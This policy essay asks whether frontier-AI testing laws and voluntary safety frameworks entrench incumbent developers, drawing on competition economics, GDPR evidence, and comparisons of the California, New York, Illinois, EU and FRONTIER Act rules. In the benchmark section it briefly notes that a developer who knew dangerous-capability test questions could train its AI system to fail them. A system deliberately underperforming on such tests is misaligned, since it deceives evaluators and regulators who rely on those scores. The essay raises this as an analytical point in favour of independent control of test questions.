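The market for frontier models would probably have few sellers even without a testing requirement. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that it tends towards natural monopoly, where one producer can serve the market more cheaply than several could. A developer pays for computing power, data and staff before it makes a sale, then answers each extra query at low cost, so its average cost falls as use grows. The same model can plan a holiday or check a program for errors, so the upfront cost is also spread across industries.

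Entrants face other obstacles. Advanced chips are scarce, and the leading companies have contracts with the cloud providers that own them. Most of the researchers an entrant needs already work for those companies. Large technology firms hold data that nobody else can train on, and developers that once published their methods now keep them secret. Vipra and Korinek cite a projection that the computing cost of training a single model would exceed US GDP by 2036 if models kept growing as fast as they were then. Such growth cannot continue, but the projection suggests that a testing fee would be a small part of the entry barrier.

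Training costs alone would have produced some concentration in frontier AI, so the effect of testing should be measured against that level. The fact that a few companies dominate the field and also favour testing does not show that testing gave them their position.

Vipra and Korinek think regulation can weaken competition, because big companies can afford compliance more easily and may lobby for safety standards as a barrier to entry. They expect fierce competition among models behind the frontier, where computing power is cheaper and more engineers have the necessary skills. A fixed testing cost is also proportionally largest for these models, so a poorly targeted rule would do the most damage in the part of the market with the most competition.

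Concentration may have some safety benefits. Competing developers may release products too early or spend too little on safety research, and a government can monitor three companies more easily than thirty. Vipra and Korinek suggest that producers in a concentrated market may take more account of the risks they create, because they feel less pressure to hurry. But they also argue that concentration may increase risk, because monopoly profits can fund faster progress towards dangerous capabilities, a flaw in one dominant model can spread through the whole economy, and a company with more at stake has more reason to capture its regulator. They conclude that governments should use competition policy to keep the market open to challengers, and hold the leading developers to high safety standards, much as they do public utilities. The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, receives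 money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, though these conclusions don't particularly favour any of them.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company might support an expensive rule that it must also follow, because the rule raises its rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells cheaply until its competitors give up. The predator loses money in the meantime, needs larger financial reserves than its rivals, and cannot be sure of recovering its losses later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can benefit immediately, because higher-cost rivals produce less and the price goes up, even if they stay in the market. Salop and Scheffman's examples of possible methods include government regulation and mandatory product standards, which may cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

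Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Each small firm produces until the cost of one more unit, its marginal cost, equals the market price. The dominant firm serves the demand that remains. Raising rivals' costs pays if, with the dominant firm's output unchanged, the price rises by more than the firm's own average cost. The rise in price is:

rise in price = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − m) × f))

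Here m is the dominant firm's market share, and when the price rises by 1 per cent, customers cut their purchases by e per cent and the small firms increase their supply by f per cent. If e is 1, f is 2 and m is one half, the bracket comes to 2. A rule that costs the small firms $2 a unit then raises the price by $1, and the dominant firm profits as long as the rule costs it less than $1 a unit. If customers would abandon the product at any higher price, the dominant firm gains nothing.

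A test before release fits this economic model poorly, because the developer pays once for each AI model and the cost of answering another query stays the same. Hviid and Olczak (2015) analyze such fixed costs in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* and find that a firm can profit from raising everyone's, even if its own rise as much as its rivals' or more, provided that at least one rival leaves the market and the firm itself stays.

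Suppose, for example, that a firm alone in a market earns $900 million before fixed costs, while two firms would earn $400 million each, three would earn $225 million each, and four would earn $144 million each. These figures follow a standard textbook model of competition. If fixed costs are $150 million per firm, three firms can operate with a profit of $75 million each, and a fourth would lose money. If a new rule raises fixed costs to $225 million, three firms would only break even, so one leaves. The remaining two then make $175 million each, more than twice their earlier profit, even though each pays $75 million more in fixed costs. But if the rule had raised fixed costs only to $200 million, all three firms would have stayed, and their profits would have fallen to $25 million each.

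A testing rule can therefore exclude a rival in this way only if it costs enough to wipe out the rival's profit. A $5 million test could hardly do that to a developer with a billion-dollar training budget, so the leading companies would gain little against one another. The test could drive out makers of small models, but an incumbent would profit from their departure only to the extent that those models had been taking its customers or holding down its prices.

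Hviid and Olczak cite work by the economist Sharon Oster on American makers of brand-name drugs, who lobbied in the 1970s for regulation that would put producers of generic drugs at a disadvantage. A generic is a close substitute for the branded product, so a brand-name company had a great deal to gain from keeping it off the market. By the same reasoning, an AI testing rule is more suspect if it burdens cheap models that can do the same work as an incumbent's expensive one.

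Both theories describe a firm that can get the rule it wants. A donor who funds evaluators has much less control over the outcome, and may hold shares in companies whose profits the rule would reduce.

### When safety pressure helps the entrant

Safety requirements can also make it easier for new companies to enter a market. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, model a market in which an incumbent must meet a strict safety standard to protect its reputation, while a new company can meet a looser one. They say the standards differ because regulators often ask more of developers that use a lot of computing power, and because the public is more likely to discover failures in a product with many users.

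In the model, each company has a stock of training examples. It labels some with the best-performing answer and the rest with the safest answer, then fits a linear regression to them all. The two kinds of answer partly conflict, so labelling more examples for safety makes performance somewhat worse. Each company chooses the mixture that performs best within its safety limit. The barrier to entry is the number of examples a new company needs to match the incumbent's performance.

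In the simplest case, the incumbent has unlimited data but must meet a safety limit, and the entrant has no such limit. The entrant can catch up with a finite amount of data because the incumbent's safety limit causes a loss of performance that more data cannot remove, and the entrant only has to bring its own error below that level. The entrant needs more data if the incumbent's limit is loose, or if the safest answers are mostly also the best-performing ones, because the incumbent then loses less performance.

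Jagadeesan and colleagues then give the incumbent a limited dataset. If the dataset is small, the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent has. Over a middle range, the amount the entrant needs grows more slowly than the incumbent's dataset. With a growth rate taken from research on language models, when the incumbent's dataset becomes 16 times as large, the entrant needs only about eight times as much data as before. Beyond that range, more data for the incumbent hardly raises the amount the entrant needs.

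The entrant's advantage shrinks quickly once it has to meet a safety standard of its own. The advantage depends on the gap between how much performance each company would lose to its safety limit if both had unlimited data. With the same growth rate, each halving of a wide gap multiplies the data the entrant needs by nearly eight, and each halving of a narrower gap multiplies it by about 15. If the standards are equal, the gap is zero and the advantage disappears.

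So the model supports opposite conclusions about testing depending on who has to pass the test. A law that holds every developer to the same standard removes the entrant's advantage. It also imposes the cost F from the earlier example, which the model leaves out because it counts only data. The result could reverse even without a law if customers forgave a safety failure by a familiar company but left an unknown one after the same failure, because the incumbent would then face the looser standard.

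The effect on competition also depends on how much a safeguard reduces performance for paying customers. Claude Fable 5 reroutes certain requests to a weaker model, which makes no difference to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet but could drive a security researcher to a competitor with fewer restrictions. If most customers never encounter the safeguards, an entrant gains little by leaving them out.

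Where entrants do gain, the public may be less safe as a result. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that smaller companies enter the market by exploiting their freedom to commit more safety violations, and call this a race to the bottom. A legislature that exempts small developers from testing encourages competition partly by accepting less of the safety that testing was meant to provide. That exchange may be reasonable if the exempt models are too weak to be dangerous, but not otherwise.

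### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is an example of how compliance costs can affect a digital market. It restricts how companies anywhere in the world use the personal data of EU residents, and fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's global revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, video hosting, audience measurement and similar services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites' use of suppliers had fallen 15 per cent and market concentration had risen 17 per cent. Websites were more likely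 to drop small suppliers than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

By the end of the year, both measures had returned to their earlier levels in the market as a whole, but concentration was still 6.3 per cent higher in advertising, which regulators had examined most closely. The overall recovery may hide a lasting loss, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show how much growth would have happened anyway. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have relaxed their compliance when they noticed. A rule with stronger enforcement might have had a longer effect.

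Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues also found that concentration rose. Their paper, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that most suppliers lost market share. Websites with audiences outside the EU also cut their connections to suppliers, although the law did not bind them.

In this case, customers' choices caused much of the exclusion. A website worried about its own legal risk had a reason to keep the suppliers it expected to comply best, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that these may have been the large ones. Similarly, a hospital or bank might prefer an AI model with well-known test results to one from a smaller developer that the law exempts from testing. The exemption would then save the smaller developer the cost of testing without protecting its sales, so the developer might pay for testing anyway. Cheap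 access to a trusted evaluator could help such a company more than an exemption would.

The loss was larger and lasted longer among mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 per cent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

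Janßen and colleagues explain the decline with a model much like the entry example above. The GDPR raised the cost of developing an app and reduced its expected revenue, since developers could no longer use personal data so freely for advertising. The number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total, because developers are poor at predicting which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 per cent, not counting any gain in privacy. This estimate comes from a simulation of the market and is less certain than the counts of apps.

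The app makers resemble the developer with the $5 million model, though most had far smaller budgets. Many apps cost little to make, so even a modest legal bill could exceed their likely earnings. If a testing law covered every company that trains or adapts a small AI model, a similar collapse in entry would be a serious possibility, and some of the lost models would have been valuable. The comparison is much weaker for a developer that has raised a billion dollars for a training run.

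The GDPR raised firms' costs and cut their income, whereas a test that a model passes only raises the developer's costs. If the result leads the developer to withhold the model or restrict its use, the lost sales may far exceed the cost of the test. An incumbent with several other products can survive that loss more easily than an entrant with a single product.

These comparisons all assume that dangerous models remain expensive to train. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that laws based on training compute have kept regulatory burdens on the large companies best able to bear them. But developers have found other ways to improve their models, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo expects more companies to reach the frontier if scale matters less. A high compute threshold would then miss some of the models that most need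 testing. Legislators could lower the threshold to include those models, but the law would then also cover developers for whom F is large compared with T.

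## Which developers the testing laws cover

In 2023 Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to a proposal to require companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. She told Politico that few companies could meet the terms, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy argued the reverse in the same article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He wrote that rules aimed at frontier models "would create unique hurdles and costs specifically for companies that already have vast ...". He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, because they build less dangerous systems and would not have to comply.

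Both could be right, because they had different companies in mind. Levine's start-up stays below the coverage threshold, the level of computing power, spending or revenue above which a law applies. The company Raji worried about wants to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which requires training a model large enough to need a licence. A high threshold protects the start-up but doesn't help the would-be rival, which has to cross it. A low threshold would burden both, and so would one that small firms come to exceed as training gets cheaper.

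A licence also lets an official refuse permission, which a reporting requirement does not, and Levine was defending both. In 2023 it was reasonable to fear that licensing would limit the number of developers, since the plan that RAND's Jeff Alstott sent to congressional staff aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. Politico reported that even Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, and none of them requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. Raji's objection applies to these laws only if complying with them costs enough to keep developers out, as a licence could.

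### Publication, testing and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish documents. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those that took in more than $500 million together with their affiliates in the previous calendar year. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), every covered developer must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and summarise the results for each model. It must follow this framework, which makes any promise to test binding, but it still chooses the tests and the danger thresholds. A California State Assembly committee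 noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds as California's law and imposes nearly the same duties from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and exempts academic research at the state's universities.

Legislators in California and New York considered outside audits and dropped them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final RAISE Act also lacks the audit required in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Dropping the audits mainly spared the largest developers. This looks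 more like shielding incumbents than excluding their competitors, although the texts don't show who secured the change.

Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to retest the model. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass. The act also disqualifies an auditor if either it or the developer has a financial interest in the other. This would exclude an evaluator that owns shares in the developer, but the act does not address evaluators whose donors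 own those shares.

California returned to outside checking in September 2026 with SB 813. The law lets organisations apply for designation as independent verification organizations (IVOs), which check AI systems against set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that no developer has to use one.

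The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that requires developers to test their models. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider, regardless of its revenue, must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously.

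U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June 2026. It would have required outside audits every six months for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the website Your AI Reference (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which was still in committee in September (LegiScan, 2026). It would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards are adequate and recommend corrections. Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its remaining catastrophic risk, which is a harder question than the one Illinois auditors must answer.

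| Law or bill | Developers covered | What they must publish | Testing or outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations; "large" above $500 million a year | Model report; framework and test summaries if large | Only what the developer's own framework promises |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2027, audits from 2028) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus audit report | Yearly compliance audit if large |
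| California SB 813 (enacted) | None by compulsion | Nothing | Voluntary check by a designated IVO |
| EU AI Act (in force) | More than 10^25 operations, whatever the revenue | Summary of training data | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | "Large" above $500 million a year | Framework and model report | IVO audit every six months if large |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations; over three years, "large" above $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; "very large" above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Model report; framework and audit report if large | Yearly compliance audit if large; IVO assessment at least every six months if very large |

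Under New York's law and the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This resembles a licence, but the developer has to provide names, addresses and owners rather than proof of safety. The public would also learn little about investor-donors from the statement, because a private company has to list owners with stakes of 5 per cent or more, while a publicly traded one lists only those with at least 50 per cent.

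### Three developers under the same laws

Suppose an incumbent took in $20 billion last year and sells its models in Europe and all three states. Every law in the table that binds developers covers it, as Levine predicted. But the incumbent has probably done much of the work already. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks as "an industry best practice". Latham & Watkins advise developers that already comply with California's and New York's laws that Illinois's law will require no significant new spending for more than a year. The former congressional staffer described a similar situation to Wei and colleagues, in which a law requires everyone to do what a large company already does.

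Suppose a challenger has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spent $2 billion on AI. Its revenue was $600 million last year and $800 million over the past three years. It has just become a large developer in all three states, so it needs a framework, test summaries and quarterly reports on the risks of using its models internally. If the audit cost $5 million, the price of the hypothetical test in the earlier cost example, it would take 0.8 per cent of the challenger's revenue and 0.025 per cent of the incumbent's. The challenger's share is about 33 times larger, but it would hardly keep out a company that has raised $2 billion.

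Timing could hurt a challenger more than the price of an audit. An incumbent that was already large when Illinois passed its law in July 2026 had almost 18 months to prepare for its first audit. A developer that first qualifies after the start of 2028 has 90 days before it must retain an auditor. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to be eligible to audit at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The best auditors could therefore be busy with a challenger's competitors by the time it needs one. The challenger gets some warning because the test uses the previous year's revenue, and a legislature could remove most of the problem by giving newcomers a full year instead of 90 days.

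Penalties would also hurt the challenger more. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, or 61 per cent of the challenger's annual revenue but less than 2 per cent of the incumbent's. The incumbent could afford to contest a doubtful reading of the rules while the fines accumulated, but the challenger would probably have to give in.

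In other respects the bill places lighter demands on the challenger than the earlier draft did. Under the draft, the challenger, with $600 million in revenue, would have needed IVO audits twice a year. Under the bill it would face a yearly compliance audit, and only very large developers would need an IVO. The revenue threshold for IVO audits rose from $500 million to $5 billion, but the new figure covers three years, or about $1.7 billion a year. Obernolte's revision thus moved the most expensive requirement away from challengers and onto incumbents, which is the opposite of what the exclusion argument predicts.

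If the challenger had earned $450 million in revenue last year, the three states would require it only to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about risk and publish the short report on each model, which covers only what the company would already know. This is the best evidence for Levine's side. American state laws require little of even a start-up that has reached the frontier until it has large sales. In Europe the same start-up would have to evaluate its model in full, as would one that had used only a fifth as much computing power.

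The third developer is a small firm that adapts another company's model to rank job applicants. It has $8 million in revenue and uses 10^22 operations for the extra training, a ten-thousandth of the American threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. The wording of the New York and California laws also supports excluding the small firm, because they count the computing power that the developer itself has used. Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act lack that phrase, and both add the original training run to the total for a modified model. A literal reader could argue that anyone who adapts a big enough model becomes a frontier developer. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this,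 and the small firm would still owe only the lightest duties, but clearer wording would save it from paying for legal advice.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The small firm with the job-screening product uses far less and is exempt, but its product may still treat applicants unfairly. The threshold does not account for how a model is used, whereas Kalkar and colleagues argue that the need for independent evaluation depends on an organisation's use of the model. For example, the same model may need an evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

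### When training gets cheaper

Small developers could lose their exemption over time if the thresholds aren't updated. The figure of 10^26 operations is fixed, but the price of that much computing falls as chips improve. Suppose such a training run costs $100 million today and the price halves every two years. Six years later it would cost $12.5 million, and many more companies could meet the legal definition of a frontier developer without being any closer to the technical frontier.

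As training gets cheaper, more small firms can reach any given number of operations. New York's original bill would have excluded those that spent less by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The final act dropped that condition to match California's definition, MultiState reports. Both states now rely on the revenue test to protect small firms. A company newly able to afford a run of 10^26 operations would enter the lower tier and owe the short report, but it would not need a framework until its revenue passed $500 million.

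The AI Act has no revenue test, but it lets the European Commission amend the Act's threshold as chips and training methods improve. If the Commission were slow to do so, Europe would be where a full testing duty reached ordinary start-ups.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that raised $3 billion and trained a frontier model but sold nothing would not have to publish a framework in California. If it used the model only internally, it would not have to publish a report on the model either. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test but keeps a $50 million revenue test, so the same laboratory would stay in the lowest tier. A bank that trained one frontier model would immediately count as large in California, because the law counts a company's revenue from every source.

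Better methods also make training cheaper by letting developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Caputo warned that a dangerous model could then fall below the threshold. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, which the legislature could broaden or narrow.

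Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department official in charge would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but never lower them. Yet the bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would often be a reason to lower the computing threshold. The ban on lowering thresholds would guarantee small developers that the law would not be extended to them that way, but it would also mean missing some dangerous models that are cheap to train.

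A threshold that can only rise could also help an incumbent. An official under political pressure might raise the threshold for very large developers until one of them fell below it and no longer needed an IVO. States could not easily make up for this, because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, according to Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill offers some protection against this, because the thresholds must still cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and the official must publish the reasons for each decision.

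### Open-weight developers

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users, and repair or withdraw the model. Once an open-weight developer releases a model, it cannot monitor, repair, or recall the copies people have downloaded, or block anyone from using them, and users can remove its safeguards with further training. It also could not rely on a filter like Claude Fable 5's, because anyone running the model could switch it off. The same test result can therefore have very different consequences for the two companies.

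Suppose two developers each expect to earn $300 million from a new model, one by selling access and the other by releasing the weights and selling support. Each has a one in five chance of a test result above its danger threshold. The first would respond by adding a filter that costs it 5 per cent of its sales, or $15 million. The second would have to withhold the weights and lose the whole $300 million. Even if the test costs both the same, the first developer's expected loss is $3 million and the second's is $60 million. The open-weight developer could reduce its loss by selling access instead, but it would then compete directly with incumbents that already do so. It could also leave hazardous material out of the training data, though this would make the model somewhat less useful in biology or security.

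Testing seems most likely to exclude a serious rival here, because the damage comes from the test's result, and being able to pay for the test doesn't prevent it. Incumbents would also gain most here, because a free model that does the same work as theirs limits what they can charge.

Defenders of testing reply that the features that make a bad result so damaging for open-weight developers also make their models riskier. If users find a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can often fix the fault for everyone, but it cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and unless the order provided otherwise, the suspension would extend to versions made by modifying its weights. But it would bind only the developer,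 its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them, so someone who had downloaded the weights independently could apparently go on using them. Testing an open-weight model before release may be the last chance for anyone to prevent harm, so it is reasonable to make that test more demanding.

That reply is convincing when a release would add a new danger. It is much weaker if a comparable open-weight model is already in circulation, since withholding another one would prevent little harm and would still reduce competition. The state laws exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot cite a rival's model in its defence. The FRONTIER Act repeats that exclusion. Its definition of catastrophic risk, however, counts help with weapons only if the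 assistance "is not publicly available", which might let a developer argue that an earlier open-weight model already offered as much. Legislators who want to test open-weight models without favouring incumbents should specify in the law whether developers can cite models already in circulation.

So far American law has put little of this burden on open-weight developers. Releasing weights counts as deploying a model, so they owe the same reports as other developers, and under the state laws, large developers have to describe their security only for unreleased weights. None of the three states forbids a release after a bad test result. A large developer could adopt a framework that allows such a release, as long as it published and followed the framework.

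The FRONTIER Act would require more. A company that had sold access to a model might have to publish a new report before releasing the weights. Very large developers would also have to satisfy an IVO that their "risk-monitoring" was adequate, which is difficult when copies of the model run on other people's machines. The IVO could reasonably require more thorough testing before release to make up for weaker monitoring afterward. A smaller open-weight developer would not have to satisfy an IVO but could still receive an emergency order.

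In Europe, small open-weight developers have the strongest complaint. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A start-up that releases a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations therefore has to evaluate it in full, even if it gives the model away and has hardly any income.

None of these laws requires the firm that ranks job applicants to test for catastrophic risk, but the firm would still be affected if its supplier stopped releasing weights. It would have to find another open-weight model or rent access from a larger company, which could change the price or withdraw the model.

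## Voluntary frameworks and who sets the tests

Large developers still write their own safety frameworks under the new laws in California, New York and Illinois, much as they did before any law required one. Voluntary testing could exclude rivals if it became a requirement for them, or protect incumbents if it persuaded legislators not to impose stricter rules. So far there is more evidence of protection than of exclusion, though less than critics suggest.

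### What the developer decides

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to applying certain safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Anthropic noted that more than 16 frontier companies had committed to safety plans of this kind by the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

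Under a voluntary framework, the developer makes every decision about testing. It chooses which dangers to test for, sets the thresholds, picks the evaluator, and decides how much the evaluator can see and what it may publish. A lenient choice at one step can undo strict choices at the others. For example, an evaluator that is free to publish anything still cannot report a danger in an internal model that the company has never shown it.

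A developer can also change its own framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. A company that stops alone may lose customers to less careful competitors, so there was always reason to doubt such a promise. For the same reason, a voluntary framework is least dependable when following it would hurt the developer most. California's law requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks, but it doesn't prevent the change.

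Someone also has to keep writing new test questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how a fixed test wears out:

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ B

B is the test's validity, the sum of what its questions contribute. A question contributes most when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do, and less once developers have been able to prepare for it. Suppose a new test has 100 questions that each add 1 to B. Two years later, half are too easy to separate the leading models and add nothing, and leaks have reduced the contribution of each of the others by 60 per cent. B has then fallen from 100 to 20, and the noise is five times as large.

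Writing replacement questions takes scarce experts and gets more expensive as models improve. Private test-makers tend to invest too little because they receive only part of the benefit to society. Esposito and Zhang also argue that whoever controls the tests gains power over the public account of AI progress. They want test-makers to publish their procedures, keep current questions secret and accept independent governance.

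Their model covers tests on which developers want high scores. On a dangerous-capability test, a developer may prefer a low score, and if it knew the questions, it could train its AI system to fail them. Independent control of the questions therefore matters at least as much for these tests as for ordinary benchmarks.

### How a voluntary scheme could exclude rivals

Rivals can ignore a voluntary framework until someone they depend on demands the same tests.

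A government buyer, such as an army or a health service, could buy only models that an approved evaluator had tested. A challenger still waiting for an evaluator would then lose the contract even if its model was harmless. Governments can also use their buying power against incumbents. The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over how the government may use AI, including in autonomous weapons. A federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction on March 26, 2026, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

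An insurer could also insist on testing. Suppose it charges $2 million a year to cover a developer with a recognised certificate and $10 million to cover one without. The extra $8 million would be 1.3 per cent of revenue for a challenger with sales of $600 million, but 0.04 per cent for an incumbent with sales of $20 billion. Charging more for an untested model is reasonable, but it becomes a problem for competition if the only recognised certificate comes from a body that the incumbents run.

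A court could treat voluntary testing as part of the legal standard of care. In a negligence case, other developers' practices are evidence of what a careful developer would have done. If all the large companies invite outside evaluators, a small company that doesn't may look careless.

None of this would need a new statute, so small firms might not get the protection of a coverage threshold. An insurer or a court could expect the same test from a company with $8 million in revenue as from one with $20 billion.

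### Whether voluntary testing forestalls stricter law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that a company's safety work can weaken regulation even if it also protects people. Companies make voluntary commitments look sufficient by describing evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, but they also call the science "nascent", which makes binding rules look premature. Research grants and partnerships with government institutes give the tests more authority without making them compulsory. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to contain a larger one.

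In 2023, OpenAI urged governments to help improve "nascent" evaluation practices. A year later, Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in comments on SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models.

Both descriptions can be true. A company can sensibly hold back a model because of an uncertain test, while a legislature that wrote the same test into law might be stuck with it after better ones appeared. Deciding what to do until then is harder. The European Union required state-of-the-art evaluation without fixing the methods, which suggests that an immature science is a reason for flexible law more than for no law. Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations fail to protect anyone, and their examples show how companies argued, but not that the arguments changed any votes.

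SB 1047 is a useful test of the shielding claim. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that companies signed voluntary agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, but much of the industry then campaigned against the bill. In AI Now's view, the bill would have required only baseline documentation and review. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

But Amodei concluded in his letter that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill for other reasons, including that it might slow progress, and Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The state of the science was therefore an argument for a lighter bill, but not the main public reason for the veto.

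In other cases voluntary commitments became the basis of law, as when California based SB 53 on the companies' existing frameworks. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, goes further and argues that the EU copied the companies' own governance system "almost intact". His account fits California better than the EU. It is hard to accept for the AI Act as a whole, because a draft existed in 2021, two years before Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy.

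A law based on company practice can still shield companies if it requires only what they already do. California's decision to drop outside audits fits that pattern, although cautious legislators might have done the same after a veto. Illinois kept the audits, and Anthropic backed its bill as well as those in California and New York, The Decoder reports. A company trying to keep all regulation voluntary would be unlikely to support these bills, but one that already met most of their requirements had little to lose by doing so.

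Some critics think weak rules are as harmful as having none, because they make it look as if the problem has been dealt with. One article in Tech Policy Press that makes this argument still recommends testing AI systems before release, along with strict bans on the worst abuses, limits on data collection and antitrust enforcement. These critics want testing, but they don't want the companies to control it.

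### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. He offered them desks, access badges, a view of its training and safety procedures, and the freedom to publish key findings without editorial control (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). Ough presents the shielding argument as an advantage, suggesting that the plan might last because it could deter legislators from intervening.

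EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have access to Anthropic's offices and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity in the assessed company as one condition of an evaluator's independence. METR can meet that condition even though Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has helped fund METR.

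Two reports METR published on November 5 show what this kind of access can achieve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version of the company's report was just below two, and the company conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned of this uncertainty because an outsider had read the private version.

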